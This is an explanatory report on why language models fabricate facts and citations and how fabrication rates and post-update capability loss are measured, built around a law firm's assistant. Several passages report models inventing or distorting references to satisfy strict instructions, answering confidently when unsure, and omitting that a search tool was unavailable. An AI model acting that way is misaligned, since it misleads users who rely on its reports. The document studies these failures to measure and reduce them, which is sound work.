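When the researchers artificially strengthened the "unknown" features, a chat model declined questions about names it knew. When they strengthened the "known" features, it invented answers to questions it would otherwise have declined.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer questions are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this default. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

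The default can fail without any intervention when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. An associate who asks a follow-up question about *Harlan* could run into the same problem, because two US Supreme Court justices had that surname.

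There is strong evidence that such features exist and influence answers, because changing them changed what the models did. It is less clear how much fabrication they explain. Anthropic's researchers worked with a simplified copy of the network, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The models are also old, and later ones may decline to answer by other means.

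A model can also give a false answer when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models named the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of answers, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

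Hu and colleagues think common associations outweigh rarer ones. A description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" may still lead a model to answer Einstein, because text about relativity often mentions him. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their experiment is better evidence, though it does not show what happens inside the network.

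### Why citations are especially exposed

Citations follow a format that is common in training text, so a model can learn it as it learns spelling. The details of a particular citation are rare in that text and, like a person's birthday, can't be worked out from a pattern. For example, the fact that an appeal was filed two days late doesn't determine who the parties were. A model can therefore learn to format citations perfectly long before it learns which ones are real.

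A citation also contains several facts, all of which have to be right. If it has six parts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole citation is right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

The wording of the request also makes fabrication more likely. The associate asked for authority showing that a court may accept a late appeal, which presupposes that such authority exists, so the natural continuation is the name of a case.

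The singleton theory does not easily explain invented references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause them, because books and articles tend to appear more than once in training text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper and suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The theory may fit court judgments better than articles, since researchers publicize their own papers and many judgments are never cited later.

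Models seem to cite a work more accurately when it appears more often in their training data. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. For less common papers, models often get the title and main authors right but the numbers wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also sometimes invented whole papers. With reasoning on, 25 of the 57 papers they invented were surveys or reviews, whose titles are easy to construct because "a comprehensive review" can follow almost any topic.

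### Reasoning training and fabrication

Reasoning models learn mainly from tasks in which an automatic checker scores the final answer. This training can help a model calculate a deadline, because the intermediate steps lead to the answer. Its benefit for citations is less obvious, because a model cannot calculate the name of a case it never learned.

Findings conflict on whether reasoning models hallucinate more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several studies in which reasoning models made more factual errors, including one study of long answers. However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5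 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

These results measure different things. A new model such as GPT-5 differs from its predecessor in its data and other training, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Studies may also differ in whether they count false statements in the reasoning, the final answer or both.

*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect by following one chemistry model through its training. These are the shares of claims in its reasoning that were fabricated:

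| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% |
| After training on worked examples | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning that scored only the answer | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the claims | 4.3% |

Scoring only the answer had almost no effect on fabrication, while checking the claims reduced it by about four-fifths. At least in this model, what the developers rewarded mattered more than whether they used reinforcement learning.

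In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) identified how scoring only the answer can reinforce false statements in a model's reasoning. A model might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still name Everest as the highest mountain. Because the answer is right, training makes the whole response more likely, including the false statement about Arizona.

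Researchers trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from responses that had earned a reward. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and tested the model at later stages of training. The models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward than before it. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points.

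The models learned false statements they had retracted within the reasoning about as well as those they had not retracted, with a gap of at most 0.18 points. Their likelihood of choosing "None of the above" when it was the right answer also fell by an average of 7.23 points.

The effect was strongest for hard questions, likely because of the training method, GRPO. For each question, GRPO takes several attempts, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right attempt gets a weight of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.6. If seven in eight are right, each right attempt gets a weight of only 0.125/0.33, or about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct attempt than when it appears in one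 of many.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the comparison with questions outside the training set rules out a general change in the models. The size of the effect on ordinary answers is unknown. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to generate the statements. The models answered more test questions correctly after the training, so the same training can improve a capability and teach a model new falsehoods.

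### Strict constraints and distorted facts

A model may also change a fact it has learned to make it fit the user's instructions. Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The restriction to journals was deliberately hard to meet, because much of the best-known work in computer science appears at conferences. The models had no search tool and were told to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers.

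Each column below covers 250 references. "Distorted" means the paper exists but the model wrongly presented it as a journal article.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the journals-only rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distorted | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
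| Real paper, all details right | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, both models mostly ignored the rule and listed conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it far more often but distorted roughly twice as many references. One answer listed "Autoformer", a real NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article with an invented volume and page range.

The results do not support Niimi's broad claim that this trade-off is a fundamental limitation of reasoning. The instructions did not let the models say that too few journal articles existed, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they could decline. GPT-5.2 also gave a larger number of fully accurate references with reasoning than without, and the increase in its invented references, from 20 to 27, could be due to chance. The rise in distortion is better supported because it appeared in both models.

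A distorted citation is harder to catch than an invented one. If the firm's associate asks only for decisions of the highest court, the assistant might cite a real trial court judgment and attribute it to the highest court. A search for the case name would find the judgment, and the associate might not check which court decided it. It would be safer to ask for the best authority from any court and to let the assistant answer that the highest court has not decided the point.

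### Is hallucination inevitable?

Cossio relies on a mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable, but the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it does not show that a model must state something false. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same argument to conclude that hallucination probably cannot be eliminated completely, but notes that these failures become hallucinations only when the model still gives an answer.

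*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another argument, by Banerjee and colleagues, that no program can detect every hallucination. They infer this from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop running, which no program can solve in every case. However, a model can avoid false statements without settling every question, because it can decline to answer whenever a check is inconclusive.

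In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) works out how much of the impossibility argument still holds when a system may abstain. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so the important question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements are provable, some are refutable, and others are neither. No program that always responds, even if only to abstain, can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, because its "yes" answers would separate the two groups, which logicians have proved no program can do. A program that always responds and never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that are provable or refutable.

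That limit is real, but it has little to do with *Harlan*. Imamura points out that it disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, and that it implies nothing about how often deployed models hallucinate. Checking whether a case appears in a court's database is much easier still, because a program can look it up in a finite list.

The reply that a model can decline to answer is therefore logically correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he wrote with Kalai, Vempala (2025) says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. It is difficult to do this while keeping the model useful. The database-and-calculator system avoids errors by answering only a fixed set of questions, but a general assistant has to recognize what it doesn't know on any subject. The Karpathy example shows how a familiar name can make this harder.

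Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A choice between answering more questions and making fewer errors seems unavoidable. For example, a law firm could have its AI assistant cite only cases found by searching the court's database, and decline otherwise. The assistant would then cite no invented cases, but it could not help with judgments missing from the database, and it could still misstate what a real case decided.

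## Measuring how often a model fabricates

A model that declines more questions usually makes fewer errors, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate. Suppose the law firm tests two assistants on 100 questions about real judgments, such as the year of a decision. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

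### Three error rates from the same answers

Model B's 10 wrong answers are 10% of all 100 questions, 15% of the 65 it attempted, and 22% of the 45 it did not get right. The same rates for model A are 40%, 40% and 100%. Model B has lower rates on all three measures, but model A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 55%.

The choice between the two models depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, model A scores 60 − 40*k* and model B scores 55 − 10*k*. Model B is ahead whenever *k* is more than one-sixth. In a court filing, the harm to a firm from citing an invented case is surely far more than one-sixth of the benefit from citing a real one.

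The three error rates can also disagree with each other, as two more models show:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per attempt | Errors as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 10% | 15% | 22% |
| C | 2 | 3 | 95 | 3% | 60% | 3% |
| D | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Ranked from best to worst, the models are C, D, B, A by errors per question and D, B, A, C by errors per attempt. By errors as a share of all responses that were not correct, C is first, B is second, and A and D tie for last.

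A firm needs errors per question to predict how many false answers its staff will receive, while an associate needs errors per attempt to decide whether to trust an answer they already have. The last column measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. It is useful for studying that tendency but misleading as a guide to quality, because model C scores well despite being nearly useless, and model D is excellent but gets the worst possible score.

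Published hallucination rates do not always come with a denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5 had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA, and described the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated". If the 49% is a share of all questions, which is the most likely reading, the model gave 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. If it is a share of attempted questions, the model gave 44, and if it is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, 26.

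A wrong answer may also be a recall error rather than a fabrication. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual recall errors from fabricated entities, which do not exist, and from fictional attributions, such as an invented quotation from a real person. A wrong year for a real judgment is a recall error, while the case *Harlan v. Port Meridian Freight* is a fabricated entity. Tests of short factual answers generally count both as wrong, so they measure fabrication only indirectly.

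### Recall tests and current scores

Tests of factual recall are usually closed-book, meaning that the model has no search tool or documents. One such test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers the leading models and six subject areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

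These are recent results for some of the strongest public models:

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Accuracy 79%, net score 67 (both the highest) |
| Gemini 4, two versions | AA-Omniscience v1.1, late 2026 | Hallucination rate 4% (the lowest) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | Hallucination rate 51% |
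| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test, September 2026 | Hallucination rate 4.2% |

(OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.)

Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It gave partial answers or abstained on about 9 more, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. This is far higher than Gemini 4's 4%, but the difference in wrong answers per question is much smaller. Gemini 4 gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, since 4% is a share of the questions it did not get right.

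Gemini 4 also gets fewer questions right. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the lowest of these is 64. Gemini 4 scores no higher than that and makes so few errors that its accuracy can be at most about 66%. If its accuracy is close to that limit, Gemini 4 is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one.

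Recall has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. On the firm's later leaderboard for the original questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies about 24 wrong answers per 100. Fable 5.2 got half as many wrong on version 1.1, which is harder because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

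A model's net score and its hallucination rate can both rise. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. For example, a model might give 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and abstain on 30 questions. If its successor answers 10 of those 30 questions and gets 8 right, the net score rises from 30 to 36, and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions) rises from 40% to 52%.

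On closed-book questions, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was slightly lower. The company also reports that its testers found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In OpenAI's internal test of the same two models, the rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Astra fabricated less on both tests, but the percentages are on different scales and can't be compared directly.

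The internal figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch post of September 3 first gave Astra a rate of 4.2%. Later that day the post gave 2%, and by the next evening it gave 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and test run.

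A difference of a few percentage points matters little to an accuracy of 80%, but it can double or halve a fabrication rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation did not give the number of test items. With 500 items, the margin of error for a rate of 4.2% would be about 1.8 points either way. With 5,000 items, it would be about 0.6 points, and a change to 2% would need an explanation other than chance.

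OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The test measures whether Astra makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for their reported errors.

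That choice can also make a new model look better than it is. If an old model makes arbitrary errors, it will get some of the reported questions right on a second attempt. A new model that fails equally often, but on different questions, will score even higher. The test is good evidence that OpenAI has reduced known errors, but weaker evidence about the overall error rate.

### Tests of faithfulness to a document

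A faithfulness test checks whether the document given to a model supports the model's summary or answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations and that its chief executive blamed supply chains. The summary gives the correct revenue but states that the company beat expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance.

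Two of those three claims are false, so the error rate is 67% per claim and 100% per summary. The choice of unit matters most for long answers. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.99²⁰). The same model's error rate could therefore be correctly reported as 1% per claim or 18% per answer.

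A widely used test from the company Vectara uses a specialized model to score how consistent a summary is with its source. In May 2026, the vendor CodingFleet published a blog post comparing results from this test with those from AA-Omniscience. Claude Opus 4.7 had a 12.0% error rate on Vectara's test, worse than GPT-5.5's 9.3%, but the second-best net score on AA-Omniscience. A vendor's blog is a weak source, and both models are now old, but the contrast is plausible because recalling a fact and keeping to a supplied text are different tasks.

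Faithfulness tests do not check whether the source document is accurate, so a wrong deadline based on last year's list of court holidays would pass. A consistency score can also miss omissions, which Xu and colleagues count as hallucinations when the missing information is required. For example, a summary that leaves out the dissent in a judgment contains no unsupported claim.

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks (2025) separately measure faithfulness to a document, recall, answers found by searching, and answers to questions about images. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an overall score of 68.8%. The separate scores are more informative than the overall score because, for example, a lawyer who works from attached files doesn't need a model to be good with images.

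Some newer tests check whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. Three judges grade each document and check it against the source files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is much closer to how a law firm would treat a memo with an invented case, but an all-or-nothing score does not measure how many fabrications a document contains.

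### Telling an invented reference from a careless one

A test of citation accuracy should check whether the work exists, whether its details are right and whether it supports the claim. Niimi's experiment with computer science references covered the first two but not the third, so a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain could pass.

An evaluator has to decide in advance which details of a reference must match, because an invented reference is not always easy to tell from a careless one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT gave a wrong title and the year 2002. Kalai did write a dissertation, dated 2001, but a search for ChatGPT's title would not find it.

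Walters and Wilder distinguished fabricated references from inaccurate ones in a 2023 study in *Scientific Reports*. They had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and searched for each of the 636 works cited. If a work did not exist, they counted the reference as fabricated. If it existed but the reference had, say, the wrong year or volume, they counted a citation error. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. These models are long out of date, but the two-step method is still sound.

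Published papers differ from raw model output because people write most of the references and can check the rest. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 accepted papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero counted a reference as invented if no such work existed or if the reference blended the titles and authors of several works. It treated a misspelled name, a missing author or a dead link as carelessness if the rest of the reference clearly matched a real work.

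About 1% of the papers were affected, but the share of references is far lower. If each paper listed 50 references, the 100 invented ones would be about 0.04% of the total. The company has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check a named reference. The count is probably a minimum, since a scan can miss invented references that resemble real works. The scan also can't prove that a language model produced each one, because a careless author could have merged two references by hand.

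Evaluators checking whether a reference is real should try to find the work itself. Some academic search engines list a title only because another paper cites it, so an invented reference can appear real once someone has copied it into a paper.

### Contaminated questions and wrong answer keys

If a test's questions and answers enter a model's training text, the model may score well by memorizing them. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Memorization should have raised the public scores, so this is good evidence against widespread contamination. One or two models could still be affected without noticeably changing the average.

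Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on 3, an error rate of 3%. But its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses not marked correct, will be 100%. If 3 of Fable 5.2's 12 apparent errors came from a faulty key, correcting the key would lower its hallucination rate from 57% to 50%.

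Researchers have found more reliable ways to check models' answers. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on questions about his own life, where he can recognize a false claim immediately, and reports that a few leading models made no errors. However, one person's biography is a narrow test. Liu and colleagues use artificial worlds, such as games and simulated databases, in which a program can determine whether each claim is true, though these worlds leave out much of the ambiguity of real documents.

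### Automatic graders

Most large tests need a model to grade the answers, and these graders make mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained a model to detect 11 kinds of hallucination and measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The detector scored only 36 on factual recall errors and 27 on faulty inferences from facts, often because it marked them as free of hallucination. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

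Monperrus found that leading models did much better at identifying known errors about him, with an F1 of 93 on the same scale. Grading is easier with the correct answer for reference. Xu and colleagues' detector had to find factual errors without that reference, and a firm using one model to check another's memo would have to do the same.

Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the measured rate when fabrications are rare. Suppose a model fabricates in 4% of its answers, and the grader catches 90% of the fabrications but also flags 3% of the answers that contain none. The grader will correctly flag 3.6% of all answers and wrongly flag 2.9%, for a measured rate of 6.5%. Nearly half of the reported fabrications would be false alarms. A person should therefore check a sample of the flagged answers, and a sample of the others to estimate how many fabrications the grader missed.

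### Search and substitute models

A closed-book rate does not describe an assistant that can search. Google DeepMind reported that errors fell 55% on its search test and 35% on its recall test between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so performance with search and performance from recall can improve at different rates. Search can also fail. OpenAI gave its models a task that normally requires a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times GPT-6 Astra's. This failure rate matters as much as a recall score for the law firm, because its case search can time out.

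The model named on a leaderboard may not have answered every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Claude Fable 5, because the service falls back to it in some cases. The score still fairly measures what a customer would receive if the customer's service uses the same fallback.

The firm can avoid several of these problems by testing its own assistant with its usual settings and search tool, and having a person look up every citation. But if the firm checks 100 independent citations and finds no invented ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model that invents 3 citations in every 100 would produce none in such a sample about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). To lower that limit to 1%, the firm would have to check about 300 citations and find that all of them are real.

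## Detecting a loss of capability in a deployed model

The law firm's paralegal corrected 4 of 100 dates in the month before the April update and 12 of 100 in the month after. If the update had changed nothing, each of those 16 errors would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and 4 or fewer would have fallen in the earlier month about 4% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the assistant may be no worse, because the later deadlines could have been harder. For instance, more of them may have run across a court holiday.

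To rule that out, the firm has to give both versions the same deadlines. It also needs a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and results from before the update as a baseline.

### Setting up the comparison

The tasks should come from the firm's own past work, in roughly the same proportions as they occur there. For each one, the firm should save the exact prompt, the attached files, the model's version, the settings, the date and the full response. It also has to keep the grading rule the same, since a stricter rule would lower the score even if the assistant hadn't changed.

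Testing with fixed settings can miss a loss. If the vendor lowers the default effort setting and the firm's test always requests high effort, the test will show no change while lawyers who use the default get worse answers. The firm should therefore run the tasks both with every setting fixed and through the product its lawyers use, with the current defaults. If scores fall only with the defaults, a setting has probably changed.

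Comparing a model version with itself also helps, because any difference that looks significant must be a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a "null test" and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about 33% of the time.

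### Comparing results task by task

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores every task that both versions got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of tasks that went from right to wrong, and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. If the model is no worse, each changed task is as likely to have moved in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least *b* falls among the *b* + *c* changes is then

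$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}\, 2^{-(b+c)}$$

Suppose the assistant got 96 of 100 saved deadlines right before the update and gets 88 right now. The strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks changed:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Chance of this result or a worse one if the model is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.8% |

In the last row, the new version fixed all four old errors and made 12 new ones. Since no error recurred, pairing the tasks gives no advantage, and the result is 4%, the same as for the paralegal's two separate months.

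Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 questions. Running the same setup again changed the grade on 1.3% of them, and changing the hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%, with no significant fall in accuracy. They also tested compressed versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer digits. One changed 8.7% of the grades and was as accurate as the original. Another changed 9.0%, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries. The number of changed grades is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse unless more of them change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

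Kübler and colleagues also say that their method can confidently detect a fall of 0.3 points, but this claim is less secure. Their example, from a 70-billion-parameter model, had a *p* of 0.025 on the combined questions. They made 17 comparisons, and chance would produce at least one value that low about a third of the time.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Researchers commonly plan for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a separate random sample of tasks for each version, the number of tasks per version is

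$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.80(0.20)+0.77(0.23)]}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The square brackets contain the sum of the variances of one task's result under the two versions. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does this calculation.

If both versions attempt the same tasks, only the changed results contribute noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for such paired comparisons. If a tenth of the tasks change result, the variance is about 0.10, so

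$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 870$$

Of those 870 tasks, about 57 would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If a fifth of the tasks changed result, the firm would need twice as many tasks. If it used only its 100 saved deadlines and a tenth of them changed result, the smallest fall the firm could reliably detect would be about 9 points.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing tasks whose results never change. They ran a 12,032-question test ten times with some random sampling and found 5,604 questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions still showed 86% of the changes caused by one compression method and 89% of those caused by another. A firm should still keep some easy tasks, because a broken file upload could make the assistant miss deadlines it had never missed before.

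Repeated runs matter most for agents, which take many steps and can diverge early. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent attempts at the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs through the full set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on this test takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, or 18,000 attempts per configuration.

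However, asking 100 questions 30 times each does not produce 3,000 independent tasks, so the firm should average the scores for each question and then compare those averages question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Repetition cannot make up for missing kinds of task. For example, if none of the saved deadlines falls near a court holiday, repeating the questions will not reveal a faulty holiday rule.

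### Looking at subgroups

If holiday deadlines are 5% of the set and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, the overall score drops by only 1.5 points. The firm should therefore compare each type of deadline separately. But checking 20 types, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of at least one. Holm's correction, which *evalci* offers, keeps that chance to at most 5%. With 20 types, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next smallest no more than 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

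Kübler and colleagues propose a pooled test for losses spread across many subjects and a "max drop" test for a loss confined to one. The max drop test simulates how big the largest drop would be by chance, given the number of changed answers in each subject.

A single task can also create a false overall difference. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration of an agent led another by an average of 0.054 on a family of five tasks. It led by 0.300 on one task, which contributed 0.060 to that average, so it was slightly behind on the other four combined. Keeping the result for every task makes such cases easy to find.

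### Watching for changes between tests

Full tests are too expensive to run every hour, so researchers have built cheaper checks that detect any change in a model's output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, as "Queens" and "New York City" were in the Feynman experiment. A slight change in the model or its arithmetic alters how often each token appears. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models.

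*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probability of a single token, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers. When the researchers asked about some of these changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

Checking for significance every hour would eventually produce a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) limits this risk with a running evidence score. If nothing has changed, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing 20, however often someone checks it. None of these alarms shows whether a change made the model worse, so an alarm is a reason for the firm to rerun its deadlines.

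### Three serving bugs in August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for its upcoming million-token context window. Anthropic says this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

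Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One user could therefore get repeated bad responses while another noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message. That is compatible with a low share of misrouted requests. If the share is 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected, and on Amazon's service the share peaked at 0.18%.

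On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error put Thai and Chinese characters into some English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Most answers looked normal because the error only occasionally raised the probability of an unsuitable token.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the sampling code, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed an error in a fast, approximate method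 for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's usual checks are benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the loss, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The overlapping bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

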